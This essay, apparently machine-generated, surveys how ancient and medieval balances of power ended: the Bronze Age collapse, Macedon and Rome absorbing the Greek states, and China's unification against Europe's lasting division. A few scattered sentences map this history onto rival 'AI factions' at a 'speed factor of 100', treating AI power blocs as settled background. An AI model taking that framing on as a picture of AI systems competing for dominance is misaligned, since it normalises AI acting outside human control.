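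Climate modelling helps explain why the drought was so severe, but not how people responded. Stockholm University's *Unravelling the climate behind the collapse of Bronze Age civilizations* (2026) reports Katherine Power and Qiong Zhang's simulation of the past 8,000 years. In the simulation, the worst droughts came when several natural climate cycles coincided on top of a drying trend that had lasted thousands of years. Power told Quinlan (2026), in *What 'The Odyssey' can teach us about climate chaos*, that a gradual loss of water might have reduced crops, driven people to migrate and so led to conflict.

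Conditions were worse in some places than in others. *Agropastoral and dietary practices of the northern Levant* describes crop remains from Tell Tweini, a town in the kingdom of Ugarit. Carbon isotopes in most of the crops indicate a good supply of water in both the Late Bronze Age and the Iron Age, though the early Iron Age grapes show signs of stress. Drought in Ugarit's own fields is therefore a poor explanation for the kingdom's fall.

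The older explanation for the collapse was invasion by the "Sea Peoples", the modern name for several groups that Egypt fought in about 1208 BC and again some thirty years later. An inscription of Ramesses III lists the Hittites among their victims. But the invaders brought families and cattle, and Egypt settled many survivors as colonists and soldiers. Cline thinks they were probably migrants fleeing drought and hunger, and as much victims of the crisis as its cause.

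His own explanation combines the others. He tells Big Think that none of the great kingdoms was self-sufficient. Bronze needed copper, much of it from Cyprus, and tin, most of it from what is now Afghanistan. Gold came from mines that Egypt controlled, and silver from Greece. Each kingdom could have survived one disaster, but drought, famine, migration and war came too close together for any kingdom to recover between them. Each disaster made the others worse, and trade spread the damage from one kingdom to another.

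An account that includes every proposed cause is hard to refute, but it does imply that states less dependent on others for essentials should have done better. This was true of food. Egypt, which was exporting grain, survived, while landlocked Hatti, which was requesting it, did not. The evidence on metals is weaker. Cline asks what would have happened if the tin routes had been cut, but does not show that a tin shortage brought down any particular kingdom.

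### Fewer burnt cities

Some of the evidence that a wave of city burnings accompanied the collapse is mistaken. In *Destruction and Its Impact on Ancient Societies*, Millek (2023) checked the excavation reports for 153 destructions that scholars had dated to around 1200 BC, and rejected 94 of them. Of these, 33 had the wrong date, 35 rested on slight evidence such as ash on a floor, and 26 came from citations that the excavations did not support. For example, the historian Robert Drews had dated a destruction at Kaman-Kalehöyük in Anatolia to the collapse, but it took place more than five centuries earlier.

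That leaves 59 destructions, many of them small or doubtful. Only eight affected a whole site. Ten show signs of warfare and two of earthquake, and the cause of 36 is unknown. Ugarit is one of the clearest cases of war, with dozens of weapons scattered through its streets and open spaces. But Millek found no sign of destruction at Carchemish and no clear sign at Alalakh, both of which Wilkinson includes among the places the Sea Peoples devastated.

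Millek's results weaken the case for a single wave of invaders, but they don't show that the Hittite state survived. A court can abandon its capital, and an empire can stop functioning, without a battle. Cline objects to colleagues who call the whole episode just a transition, because the word hides how much people may have suffered. He concludes that some places collapsed and others were transformed.

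### What a count of great powers misses

The collapse barely shows in Wilkinson's list. He counts three great powers in 1210 BC (Egypt, Hatti and Assyria) and four in 1200, the highest count in a century, because Babylonia had recovered. The count falls to two in 1190, Egypt and Babylonia, and returns to three in 1180, when Elam joins them. The collapse therefore interrupts the order at only one date if an order needs three great powers, and not at all if it needs only two. With a minimum of two, the run from 1300 to 1120 is the longest in the Near Eastern list.

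The count recovers so quickly partly because other states replaced the great powers that were lost. It also measures strength only relative to other states, so if all of them decline together, the strongest still qualify as great powers. Egypt still counts as one in 1120, although it had lost much of its foreign influence and was running short of money.

No state won by outlasting the others. Assyria became the sole great power in the codings by 1110, but only after Tiglath-pileser I began new conquests in about 1115, some eighty years after Hatti fell.

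Anyone who relied on Hatti for protection in 1200 BC lost it within about a decade, even though the Near East never had fewer than two great powers. Royal marriages and regular diplomacy had largely stopped by then too, and Cline estimates that the network of contacts took up to 400 years to rebuild. If his account is right, the kingdoms' dependence on one another helped to end the order without bringing it under one power. A historian who dated the end by one state's defeat of the rest would place it about ninety years too late. A simple count of rivals could similarly mislead outsiders who hope to bargain with rival AI factions.

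## Greek cities and Hellenistic kingdoms: absorption by outside powers

Unlike the Bronze Age kingdoms, the next two multipolar systems around the Aegean (those with three or more great powers) each fell to a single conqueror. Macedon, on the northern edge of Greece, subdued the Greek cities between 359 and 338 BC. Its king Alexander then conquered the Persian Empire, which his generals divided among themselves. From 200 BC, Rome overcame the kingdoms they had founded.

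### A thousand cities, few great powers

A Greek city-state, or *polis*, was a self-governing community of citizens living in a town, usually walled, and on the land around it. *An inventory of archaic and classical poleis* describes 1,035 of them from between about 650 and 325 BC, scattered from Spain to the Caucasus. Hansen (2008), in *An Update on the Shotgun Method*, finds evidence for 862 around 400 BC and thinks the true number was 1,000 or even 1,100. The evidence is patchy. For example, the inventory includes 117 cities only or mainly because Athenian officials recorded their payments to the Delian League, Athens's naval alliance, and no other alliance left such records.

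Most of these states were tiny. Among the 636 whose territory scholars can estimate, nearly two-thirds had 100 square kilometres or less, and about a tenth had more than 500. Only Sparta, Athens and Thebes ever led much of Greece. According to Quillin's (2009) review of the historian Arthur Eckstein's *Mediterranean Anarchy, Interstate War, and the Rise of Rome*, Eckstein considers the system nearly bipolar before the Peloponnesian War, weakly unipolar just after it, and multipolar the rest of the time.

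| Date (BC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 650 | Earliest secure written evidence of city-states |
| 480–479 | An alliance under Sparta defeats a Persian invasion |
| 478–404 | Athens leads the Delian League |
| 431–404 | Sparta and its allies defeat Athens in the Peloponnesian War |
| 404–371 | Sparta leads Greece, facing armed opposition from 395 |
| 371–362 | Thebes leads, after defeating Sparta at Leuctra |
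| 359 | Philip II takes power in Macedon |
| 338 | Philip defeats Athens and Thebes at Chaeronea |
| 337 | Most cities of mainland Greece join Philip's League of Corinth |

The leading cities lost their position largely because their allies deserted them. When Athens surrendered in 404 BCE, Thebes and Corinth wanted to destroy it, but Sparta refused. Within a decade, as Weapons and Warfare points out, Athens was fighting alongside Thebes and Corinth against Sparta. World History Encyclopedia's *Map of the Hellenic Leagues and Hegemonies, 4th century BCE* gives Sparta 33 years of dominance. The Greek historian Polybius, in the first book of his history, wrote that it went unchallenged for "a mere dozen years".

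Thebes was dominant for even less time. After Leuctra it freed many of the helots, the unfree labourers who farmed Sparta's land, which alarmed the Athenians enough that they joined Sparta. Thebes beat them at Mantinea in 362, but its best general, Epaminondas, died in the battle and nobody could replace him. By the 350s, according to Macmillan's *Greek Political Disunity*, no city controlled anything beyond its own territory.

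The cities were also bad at turning conquests into lasting strength. *The Unity of the City-State Culture of Ancient Greece* (Hansen, 2006) notes that they very seldom gave citizenship to foreign settlers. The Delian League had at least 330 members, which gave Athens money or ships, but their people did not become Athenians, so they had little reason to stay when Athens weakened.

Balancing worked in that every bid for leadership provoked a coalition that ended it. But it did not keep the peace or protect every member. Eckstein's figures, as Quillin gives them, include about forty known cases of a state being destroyed, and Athens was at war in two of every three years between 497 and 338.

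### Philip's two decades

Philip came to power just after the Illyrians, Macedon's western neighbours, killed his brother the king and some 4,000 soldiers. As a youth he had spent about three years as a hostage in Thebes, which then had the best army in Greece. He gave his infantry longer pikes and drilled them year round. In 356 he took a gold-mining district in Thrace, in 352 he gained control of Thessaly and its cavalry, and in 348 he destroyed Olynthus, the strongest city on his coast. Athens fought him for years, mostly at a distance, and made peace in 346.

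Athens and Thebes did not ally until late 339, when Philip's army was already in central Greece, and he beat them at Chaeronea on 2 August 338. Philip had been growing visibly stronger for two decades, but the one coalition with a real chance of stopping him lasted less than a year. At a speed factor of 100, his rise would take about eleven weeks and the coalition would last under four days.

Philip settled for hegemony and did not annex most of the cities. Members of the League of Corinth kept their own constitutions, swore to remain at peace with one another and promised troops for a war against Persia under his command. Sparta refused to join, and Philip left it alone.

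Hansen shows that only the leading cities had more than three centuries of independence and then lost it within two decades. Between about 450 and 350, hundreds of cities joined federal states, which usually took in a whole region. Many others were subject to Athens, Sparta or the Persian king. By the time Philip became powerful, the fully independent city was no longer the most common kind of Greek state. Athens and Thebes lost their standing as great powers at Chaeronea, but Hansen writes that the other cities "hardly noticed the difference".

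Thebes revolted in 335 BC, and Alexander razed it and sold the survivors into slavery. But most cities went on governing themselves, and Hansen traces the polis as a political institution into the sixth century AD, about nine hundred years after the great-power order among the cities had ended.

### From Alexander's empire to three kingdoms

Alexander invaded the Persian Empire in 334, and by 330 he held its capitals and its king was dead. Alexander died in 323 without an heir able to rule. His generals fought over the empire for four decades, and most of them hoped at some point to take all of it. Antigonus the One-Eyed came closest, but a coalition of the others defeated and killed him at Ipsus in 301.

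After 281, three dynasties remained. The Ptolemies ruled Egypt, the Seleucids ruled from Asia Minor to Iran and beyond, and the Antigonids, descendants of the king defeated at Ipsus, secured Macedon about five years later.

| Date (BC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 334–323 | Alexander conquers the Persian Empire and dies |
| 323–281 | His generals fight over it |
| 281–202 | Ptolemies, Seleucids and Antigonids balance one another |
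| 202–200 | Macedon and the Seleucids attack Ptolemaic possessions |
| 200–197 | Rome defeats Philip V of Macedon |
| 192–188 | Rome defeats the Seleucid king Antiochus III |
| 171–168 | Rome defeats Macedon again and abolishes its monarchy |
| 146 | Rome destroys Carthage and Corinth and rules Macedon as a province |
| 64 | Rome annexes Syria, the last of the Seleucid lands |
| 30 | Rome annexes Egypt |

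Alexander built his empire in eleven years. His successors took about four times as long to settle its division, and the resulting balance of power lasted some eighty years.

Egypt was the strongest of the three for most of that time. It had the largest revenue and the best fleet, and it could field over 70,000 soldiers. The Seleucids could raise almost as many, and Macedon about 40,000. Egypt and the Seleucids fought four wars between 274 and 217, mainly over southern Syria. Macedon and the Seleucids usually stayed on good terms, and Egypt paid Greek cities to make trouble for Macedon. All three kingdoms survived these wars.

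According to Quillin, Eckstein argues that the Hellenistic kings wanted as much as ever but each lacked the strength to take it. Some other historians have concluded that the kings had learned to limit their ambitions. If Eckstein is right, the balance depended on all three kingdoms remaining strong, and it was likely to fail soon after one weakened.

The kings' rivalry benefited some of the Greek cities. In about 315, Antigonus the One-Eyed proclaimed that the Greeks should be free and have no foreign garrisons, and Ptolemy soon issued a similar proclamation, because neither wanted the other to have the cities' goodwill. The promises were often empty, but Hansen finds that the typical "independent" city of the period was a democracy whose freedom a king had guaranteed in writing.

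Egypt weakened first. To defeat the Seleucids at Raphia in 217, Ptolemy IV had armed large numbers of native Egyptians, who came home confident that they could do without a Greek king. By about 207, much of Upper Egypt was in revolt. Ptolemy died in 204 and left the throne to a small child. Philip V and Antiochus III then reportedly agreed to divide the boy's possessions. According to Mommsen's *The History of Rome*, Antiochus was to have Egypt and Cyprus, and Philip Cyrene, Ionia and the Cyclades. Historians dispute whether the kings made this pact, though Quillin finds Eckstein's case for it compelling. Both kings did attack, and by the middle of 200 Antiochus held the Levant and Philip had taken cities all around the Aegean.

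### Rome comes east

In 217, while Hannibal's Carthaginian army was in Italy, an Aetolian politician named Agelaus reportedly warned a peace conference at Naupactus that whichever side won the war in the west would come for Greece next. He urged Philip to protect the Greeks as he would his own body and to watch the "clouds that loom in the west". Some modern scholars suspect that a later writer invented the argument with hindsight. The conference made peace, but the Aetolians soon complained that it had deprived them of plunder. In 215 Philip allied with Hannibal, and a few years later the Aetolians allied with Rome against Philip.

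When the crisis came, Egypt and several Greek states, among them Rhodes and Pergamum, asked Rome for help against the two kings. Rome had just beaten Carthage, and its assembly at first voted against another war but then reversed its decision. Rome declared war on Philip in 200. Philip lost a decisive battle in 197 and gave up his possessions in Greece. The Roman commander announced that the Greek cities were free, and by 194 the legions had gone home.

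The Romans returned within three years to fight Antiochus, who lost nearly all of Asia Minor. In 168 they destroyed the army of Philip's son Perseus at Pydna, then split Macedon into four republics. Also in 168, another Seleucid king, Antiochus IV, was close to taking Egypt when a Roman envoy met him outside Alexandria and ordered him to leave. The envoy drew a circle in the sand around the king and told him to answer before he stepped out of it, and Antiochus left Egypt.

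After Pydna, Rome took about a thousand prominent Greeks to Italy as hostages. One of them was Polybius, who set out to explain how the Romans had brought almost the whole inhabited world under their rule in "less than fifty-three years", from 220 to 167. Other start and end dates are just as reasonable.

Polybius placed Rome's first step towards greatness in 387 or 386, when it recovered from a Gallic occupation of the city. Rome then spent more than a century subduing Italy, and another twenty-four years fighting Carthage for Sicily. By 220 it had completed the slowest part of its expansion. The Greek East alone took less time, 32 years from the declaration of war on Philip to Pydna. The subtitle of Eckstein's *Rome Enters the Greek East*, reviewed in 2013, dates the whole change "from anarchy to hierarchy" to between 230 and 170.

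The end date depends on what counts as rule. In 167 BC Rome had no province east of the Adriatic, and the Seleucids and Ptolemies still had their thrones. But Rome had hegemony, since it could order a king to leave Egypt and he obeyed. Rome began ruling Macedon directly in 146, and Egypt kept its own monarchs until 30 BC. Counted from 200, the takeover lasted 32 years if hegemony is enough and 170 if every great power had to lose its independence. Polybius later extended his history to 146 because he thought success alone was no basis for judging the Romans.

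The earlier date mattered more to smaller states. Rhodes had prospered for over a century by staying on good terms with all the kings. During Rome's last war with Macedon, it offered to mediate. After Pydna, the Senate punished it by taking its mainland territory and setting up a tax-free port at Delos to compete with its harbour. Two of the three old kingdoms still existed, but Rhodes no longer had another power to turn to.

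### Why Rome won

Eckstein starts from the absence of any authority above the states that could enforce a treaty. Every state therefore had to rely on its own strength, and each one that armed itself frightened its neighbours. He argues that Rome was extremely warlike and brutal, but no more so than the Greeks, Samnites, Celts and Carthaginians it fought.

In that case, aggression cannot explain why Rome won and the others lost. As Quillin recounts, Eckstein attributes Rome's success to its approach to citizenship. Rome separated citizenship from ethnic origin and place of residence, so it could turn defeated neighbours into Romans, and its citizen body grew far larger than that of any other ancient city-state. It also obliged its Italian allies to supply troops. A Roman count from 225 BC listed more than 700,000 men in Italy fit to bear arms. These were potential recruits rather than an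 army, but no Hellenistic king had a comparable pool to draw on.

The wars fit this explanation well. According to Polybius, Rome won its first war with Carthage despite losing about 700 large warships to Carthage's 500. In 216 Hannibal destroyed the largest army Rome had ever raised, and Rome then raised more armies. Macedon, by contrast, lost one war in 197 and another in 168, each through a single battle.

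Eckstein's third element is the Greek appeal to Rome in 201–200 BC. Egypt's weakness had upset the eastern balance, and the threatened states tried to restore it by bringing in a distant power. Kaufman and colleagues see this as a general problem with balancing. Distance makes a power look less dangerous, so states may reasonably side with a stronger, distant power against a weaker neighbor, only to find later that they have helped the real threat remove its main rival.

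The best-known rival explanation comes from the historian William Harris, who argued in 1979 that Rome was an exceptionally aggressive society and that its only direct motive for entering Greek affairs after 201 BC was its own imperialism. Eckstein replies that nobody can call Rome exceptional without comparing it with its neighbours, and when he does so he finds the same militarism nearly everywhere. Quillin thinks this demolishes the claim that unusual aggression explains Rome's rise.

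Quillin is less convinced that fear explains Rome's wars. The consul who persuaded the assembly to fight Philip seems to have exaggerated the danger of an invasion of Italy, which suggests that Roman leaders had reasons for war that they did not share with the voters. Rome also kept fighting in Spain and destroyed Carthage when Rome no longer had a serious rival. Eckstein's detailed account stops in 188, before those wars.

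Erich Gruen, who taught Eckstein, instead argued that the quarrels of the Greek states drew Rome into an empire it had not planned. Polybius knew of Greeks who held a similar view, but he rejected it, insisting that the Romans had come to aim at universal dominion and had achieved it. According to the 2013 review, Paul Burton, a former student of Eckstein's, objects that Rome gained its position by building relationships as well as by violence. The Aetolians, Rhodes and Pergamum all fought on Rome's side at various times, which lends his objection some support.

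Most of this dispute is about motives, and the sources for Roman motives are speeches and histories by writers who wanted to justify something. The evidence about manpower is firmer and explains more about the pace of the conquest, because Rome could keep fighting after losing battles and its opponents usually could not.

### Do balances fail only when an outsider arrives?

It is doubtful, as a general rule, that a balance holds among its members or that it fails when a larger power enters from outside, although these two endings suggest both.

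The Greek cities support the first half of the claim, since no city dominated the rest for long. The Hellenistic kingdoms do not, because their balance was already breaking down in 202 BC, two years before the legions arrived, and Rome intervened partly for that reason. Without Rome, Macedon and the Seleucids might well have divided Egypt's possessions and left a bipolar system. Qin, which conquered the other Warring States, was also a member of the system it ended.

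Persia is the main counterexample to the second half of the claim. In 480 BC its king Xerxes led an army and fleet into Greece from an empire that stretched from Egypt to the borders of India. The Greeks' victory monument at Delphi names only 31 peoples and cities on their side. Thebes joined the Persians and Argos stayed neutral. Yet the allies destroyed much of the Persian fleet at Salamis, and without command of the sea Xerxes could not supply so large an army so far from home. At Plataea the following year, the Greeks defeated the force he had left behind.

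The political scientist Richard Little, one of the editors of the Kaufman and colleagues volume, treats the Aegean and the Hellespont as an important barrier to Persia. But the editors also note that the Romans used the whole Mediterranean as a supply route, so water alone does not protect a balance of power. The timing of the Greek coalitions probably mattered too. Sparta, Athens and their allies formed their league in 481, before Xerxes crossed into Europe, whereas Athens and Thebes did not ally until Philip had almost reached them.

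Persia later found a cheaper way to influence Greece. It paid for the fleet with which Sparta defeated Athens, and ten years later it paid Athens, Thebes and Corinth to fight Sparta. By giving and withdrawing this support, Persia got what it most wanted when the Greeks accepted its rule over the cities of Asia Minor under the King's Peace of 386. Persia was much larger than any Greek state, but it helped keep the Greek system multipolar for decades because a divided Greece suited it.

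Kaufman and colleagues, drawing on earlier theorists, argue that newcomers tend to preserve balances. In modern Europe, Russia and the United States entered from the edge and helped to stop states at the centre from dominating. Rome did the same at first when it stopped Philip and Antiochus, but defeating each in turn made it the sole great power.

Size is a poor guide too. Macedon was much smaller than the Persian Empire, but Alexander conquered the empire in four years.

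Whether a power counts as an outsider also depends on the date. Macedonian kings had been making and breaking alliances with Greek cities since the fifth century. Rome had sent troops across the Adriatic in 229 and fought Philip V from 214 to 205. Polybius thought that the affairs of Italy, Africa, Greece and Asia had become interconnected during Hannibal's war. By 200, then, Rome already belonged to the state system it would later dominate.

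A narrower claim fits the evidence better. Macedon and Rome built up their strength mainly where the system's leading members had little at stake. Philip fought Illyrians and Thracians, and Rome fought other Italians. By the time the members took them seriously, each could defeat any one of them and had allies among the rest. Persia was just as strong, but the Greeks anticipated the threat. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and in the Hellenistic case Agelaus's warning seventeen years in advance, if he really gave it, made no difference.

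## Europe and China: why one region stayed divided

Rome was the last state to rule most of western Europe for more than a few decades, whereas later Chinese dynasties rebuilt Qin's short-lived empire several times. Size cannot explain the difference. China south of the Great Wall covers 2.8 million square kilometres, and Europe west of a line from St Petersburg to Trieste covers slightly more than 2.5 million. A region counts as divided here if no single state rules it, however many great powers it has.

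### The two records

China's first long division lasted 550 years. It began in 771 BC, when an attack by tribal peoples broke the power of the Zhou kings, who had been overlords of the other Chinese rulers. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) lists the later long divisions, and the periods between them were roughly China's spells of unity.

| Dates | Condition of China | Approximate length |
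|---|---|---|
| 771–221 BC | Divided | 550 years |
| 221 BC–AD 220 | United under Qin and Han, with civil wars | 440 years |
| 220–589 | Divided, apart from a brief reunion under Jin | 370 years |
| 589–907 | United under Sui and Tang | 320 years |
| 907–960 | Divided | 50 years |
| 960–1127 | Mostly united under Song | 170 years |
| 1127–1279 | Divided between Song and northern rivals | 150 years |
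| 1279–1911 | United under Yuan, Ming and Qing, with civil wars | 630 years |

By these dates, China was united for 73% of the time between 221 BC and 1911. This is an upper limit, because the periods of unity include years when rebels held whole provinces or a northern state held land south of the Great Wall. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues use a stricter count of 1,142 years, or 54%. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) gives 1,418 years in one passage, or 67%.

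Marginal Revolution's *Escape from Rome* (2019) quotes a similar figure from the historian Walter Scheidel, who finds that one power dominated East Asia in 68% of the years from 220 BC to 1875. The share is lower in Wilkinson's list, which starts eight centuries earlier and so includes most of the first long division.

The western Roman Empire fell in 476, and nobody has united Europe in the 1,550 years since. Scheidel finds a balanced system in 98% of the years he counts for Europe. Ko and colleagues report 37 sovereign states there in AD 600, 61 in 900 and 114 in 1300, whereas fewer than 80 states in total ruled any part of China between AD 0 and 1800. The European figures are minimums, since the Holy Roman Empire alone may have contained up to 1,000 sovereign states.

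The contrast was not absolute. Turchin (2020), in *The Great Escape*, points out that Napoleon, Hitler and Charlemagne's successors all held areas comparable in size to Chinese empires. But these European empires were brief. China's periods of division became shorter, and none since 1279 has lasted as long as the earlier ones.

At a speed factor of 100, China's first division would last five and a half years and Europe's more than fifteen. Basing an estimate on Europe rather than early China would therefore nearly triple the time AI factions are expected to stay divided.

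### Mountains, coasts and farmland

The best-known explanation is that mountains and seas divide Europe into separate regions. The geographer Jared Diamond popularized it in 1997. He argued that China has a smooth coast, no large islands nearby, and two long navigable rivers running through a fertile heartland, whereas Europe has the Alps, the Pyrenees, several large peninsulas and Britain.

The economic historian Philip Hoffman objected in 2015 that China is much more mountainous than Europe. More than 33% of China south of the Great Wall lies above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6% of Europe. Hoffman added that northern Europe is flat, with no natural barrier between France and Germany, while mountains separate northern China from the south.

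Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues reply that the location of mountains matters more than their total area. China's highest land lies in the south and west, so it doesn't break up the great plain around the Yellow River. Europe's mountains separate regions that could each support a strong state, such as Italy, Spain and France. The researchers built a simulation to test whether this difference was enough to produce a unified China and a divided Europe.

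"The Fractured-Land Hypothesis" divides the world's land, except Antarctica, into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of 28 kilometres, about a day's walk. China has 1,415 of them and western Europe 1,285. Each hexagon has scores for ruggedness, extreme heat, extreme cold and productivity. The productivity score is based on the calories the hexagon could yield from the best grain available on its continent before Columbus. Every hexagon starts as a separate state in 1000 BC, and the simulation runs for 500 five-year periods, to AD 1500.

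In each period, a hexagon may come into conflict with one of its neighbours. Productive hexagons do so more often, and usually with productive neighbours. Conflicts can also cross up to about 330 kilometres of sea, but these are rarer. If the two hexagons belong to different states, the states go to war, and state *i* takes the disputed hexagon from state *j* with probability

π = *Y*ᵢ / [(*Y*ᵢ + *Y*ⱼ)(1 + *b*)]

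*Y* is the combined productivity of all the hexagons a state owns, and *b* is the difficulty of the terrain and climate in the harsher of the two hexagons. On easy land *b* is 0, and a state three times as productive as its opponent wins 75% of the time. In a hexagon with a mild climate and ruggedness at the 90th percentile, *b* is 2. The stronger state then wins 25% of the time, the weaker one wins 8%, and otherwise no land changes hands.

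The winner takes only one hexagon. A state at war on several borders must divide its strength among them, and it can use only a third of the strength of its overseas territories. Border hexagons occasionally secede, especially in difficult terrain and from states with long borders. Each conquest adds to *Y* and makes the next one easier, so an early lead tends to grow. The simulated states do not plan, form alliances or improve their weapons.

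Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues ran the simulation 30 times. They measured unification by squaring each state's share of a region's hexagons and adding the squares, which gives 1 for a single state and 0.2 for five equal ones. China's average passed 0.5 after about 300 periods and was close to 1 by the end. Europe's was still about 0.2 after 500 periods. The typical result there was several middle-sized states surrounded by small ones.

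The simulation reproduces the contrast, but its dates are less convincing. Period 300 is AD 500, about seven centuries after Qin's victory. The researchers reply that the early empires did not control much of the south, and that Yunnan officially became part of China only in 1276. But they also chose to make each period five years, partly because many wars last about that long and partly to limit computing. The results are therefore better evidence of which region would unite first than of how long it would take.

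### Removing the obstacles

The researchers then removed parts of the geography to see which ones mattered.

| What the simulation keeps | Result |
|---|---|
| Real obstacles and real farmland | China unites and Europe stays divided |
| Mountains and seas, but no effect of heat or cold | China still unites faster, but Europe consolidates more than before |
| Real obstacles, but equal productivity everywhere | Almost the same as with real farmland |
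| Real farmland, but no obstacles | China unites first and Europe follows a few centuries later |
| No obstacles and equal productivity | The two regions unite at about the same pace |

"The Fractured-Land Hypothesis" concludes that terrain alone is enough to explain why China unified and Europe stayed divided. But terrain isn't a necessary part of the explanation, because the location of good farmland also makes China unite first. China's richest land lies close together in the north, while Europe's is scattered.

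Terrain and farmland differ, however, in how long they keep Europe divided. Without obstacles, Europe eventually unites too, when an empire from the east of the continent conquers the west. Scattered farmland alone delays unification by a few centuries, and Europe stays divided to the end of the simulation only in runs with obstacles. This is partly a result of the model's rules. Hexagons in easy terrain never secede, so removing the obstacles also makes empires last longer.

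Starting positions made little difference. In one set of runs, the researchers began with the map of AD 250, when Rome was still whole and China had split into three kingdoms, and added random political crises. Europe became more divided and China more united. If the simulated Roman Empire collapsed, it never re-formed, while China consolidated again after every collapse.

Rome's original rise was much harder to reproduce in simulation. Neither richer harvests around the Mediterranean nor a military advantage for Rome was enough on its own to produce anything like the Roman Empire. Combining the two produced larger empires, but they did not regularly extend beyond the Alps. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues therefore treat Rome as a product of unusual luck.

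The same rules worked badly on other continents. They produced large states across sub-Saharan Africa, and put the American empires in Argentina and the eastern United States instead of Mexico and Peru. The researchers got closer to the real maps by allowing for tropical disease, the slow spread of maize and the use of seabird droppings as fertilizer in Peru. These corrections are reasonable, but the researchers made them after seeing the errors, so the improved fit is weak evidence that the rules would work in a new case.

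Turchin, who uses mathematical models to study history, found another problem in a 2020 draft of the work. Only one of 49 simulated unifications of China began near Xi'an, in the north-west, although more of the real ones began there than anywhere else. In the published version, the plain around Xi'an appears among the starting points only after the researchers add the effects of the steppe and of the region's soft, fertile soil. They thus answer part of Turchin's criticism but concede that mountains and farmland are not the whole explanation.

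Turchin also doubts that seas keep regions divided. Rome could feed a million people only because ships brought grain from Egypt and North Africa, and the Byzantine and Ottoman empires later united much of the Mediterranean coast. On the northern plain, French troops reached Moscow and Russian troops reached Paris. These conquests did not last, but he thinks topography was not the reason.

### One large threat or several

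Turchin and Scheidel give more weight to the steppe, the belt of grassland that runs about 7,000 kilometres from Manchuria to what is now Romania. Its nomads had many horses, and every adult man was a warrior. Farming states could defeat them in battle but rarely conquer them, because the nomads had no cities to capture and could retreat with their herds.

China was much closer to the threat from the steppe than western Europe was. Even Guangzhou, in the far south of China, is almost as near the steppe as Vienna is. Mountains, forests and the ocean protected China's other sides, and every major invasion before 1800 came from the north. Europe had weaker enemies on more sides, including Vikings, Magyars and Arabs.

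Ko and colleagues use a simple model to explain why one strong enemy would favour unity, while several weaker ones would favour division. A region is a line of length 1 with a frontier at each end. A state's army has strength *M* at the capital and *M* − β*t*² at distance *t* from it, where β measures how hard it is to move and supply troops. The army costs θ*M*², where θ is a constant, so doubling its strength quadruples the cost. A state can survive only if its taxes cover that cost.

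Suppose a dangerous enemy threatens the left end of the line. If two equal states share the region, the one on the left has to pay for the defence with half the region's taxes while also arming against its neighbour. An empire could station the same army there and pay for it with all the region's taxes. As the threat grows, the small state goes bankrupt before the empire.

With weaker enemies at both ends, two states can defend the region with fewer resources than one if β is large enough. An army based in the middle of the line loses β/4 of its strength by the time it reaches either frontier. If two states had capitals a quarter of the way in from each end, their armies would lose only β/16 each. β was large before modern transport. The eleventh-century Chinese scholar Shen Kuo calculated that a soldier needed one porter for an 18-day march and three for a 31-day march.

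To test the argument, Ko and colleagues compared the number of nomadic attacks on China in each decade from 220 BC to AD 1839, which averaged 2.5, with whether China was united. Each additional attack was associated with a fall of 1.2 percentage points in the probability of unity in the same decade, but a rise of almost 2 points in the next. The estimated long-run effect was larger, an increase of 6.3 points, because a united China tended to stay united. A second method, which allowed for unity also affecting the number of attacks, gave an increase of 8.3 points.

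The locations of China's capitals also fit. Beijing or Chang'an (now Xi'an) was the capital for 84% of the 1,418 years of unity in their count. Both were near the northern frontier and far from the largest concentrations of people.

This is better evidence about why China reunited than about why it first united. The data begin the year after Qin's victory, and the first great nomadic invasion of China on the researchers' list dates from the second century BC. Three of the rival kingdoms had built walls against nomads before Qin's victory, but the data cannot show whether the nomadic threat helped Qin win.

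The European half of the argument is weaker, because there is no decade-by-decade count of states to test it against. The early Middle Ages fit the argument well enough, since Charlemagne's successors faced Vikings, Magyars and Muslim forces on different fronts. But these threats mostly receded after the eleventh century, and the number of European states kept rising.

Ko and colleagues reply that early division allowed independent cities and a powerful papacy to develop, and that these later blocked would-be emperors. Hoffman also says the Catholic Church did much to stop the Holy Roman emperors. In China, by contrast, successive dynasties expanded the examinations for government office, which weakened the great local families and probably helped shorten later periods of division.

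*Escape from Rome* (Scheidel 2020) considers the steppe together with coasts, mountains and flood plains, and compares more regions. According to Reason's summary, it ranks China as the most prone to empire, followed by the Middle East and South Asia, with Europe and Southeast Asia the least prone. The extra regions help because Europe and China differ in so many ways that comparing only those two could support almost any theory.

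Even so, they do not show which part of the geography mattered most. Southeast Asia was far from the steppe, but in the Fernández-Villaverde simulation it stays fragmented because it is hot and rugged.

### Reforms and ruthlessness

Geography explains the timing of Qin's success especially poorly. Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* dates the Chinese state system from 656 BC, when a northern alliance stopped the southern state of Chu. For the next three centuries, the system behaved much as Europe's later would. Chu, Qi, Jin, Wu and Wei each became powerful and then lost their position because of opposing alliances, overexpansion or internal conflict. Qin was weaker than the other great powers for most of that time, and the terrain had not changed when the balance of power failed.

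Hui, a political scientist, attributes the change largely to reforms that Qin began in 356 BC. Qin appointed officials on merit and extended its administration down to individual households. It gave land to registered men, taxed them heavily and conscripted them. Most of these measures were not new, but Qin applied them more thoroughly than its rivals did. Before 356 BC, Qin had started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers. From then until 221 BC, it started 51 of 95 such wars and won 47 of the 51.

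Qin's methods were ruthless. In 341 BC it invited the commander of Wei's army to peace talks and took him prisoner. In 312 BC it promised Chu 600 *li* of land for breaking an alliance with Qi, then handed over 6. It also killed defeated soldiers in large numbers so that their states could not recover.

Qin's 51 wars provoked only eight allied responses, partly because its rivals were busy attacking one another. Even so, Hui does not think Qin's victory was inevitable until very late. In 247 BC an alliance under a single commander drove Qin back, and Qin then bribed officials to spread rumours that got the commander dismissed. Qin's final campaigns came within the next three decades.

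Hui argues that ambitious rulers in Europe mostly chose "self-weakening expedients". They hired mercenaries instead of conscripting their subjects, borrowed against future taxes and sold public offices. These measures raised armies quickly but left rulers close to bankruptcy and unable to hold what they conquered. France had begun to build a standing army and raise heavier taxes in the 1440s, but it also kept using mercenaries and selling offices, and its rivals copied these practices.

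Hui suggests that Europe might have followed China's path more closely if France had continued its early reforms. Revolutionary France later adopted conscription, national taxation and promotion on merit, and Napoleon came close to dominating the continent. But by then the other powers could easily see the danger, and many of the states he conquered had too little administration for him to take over.

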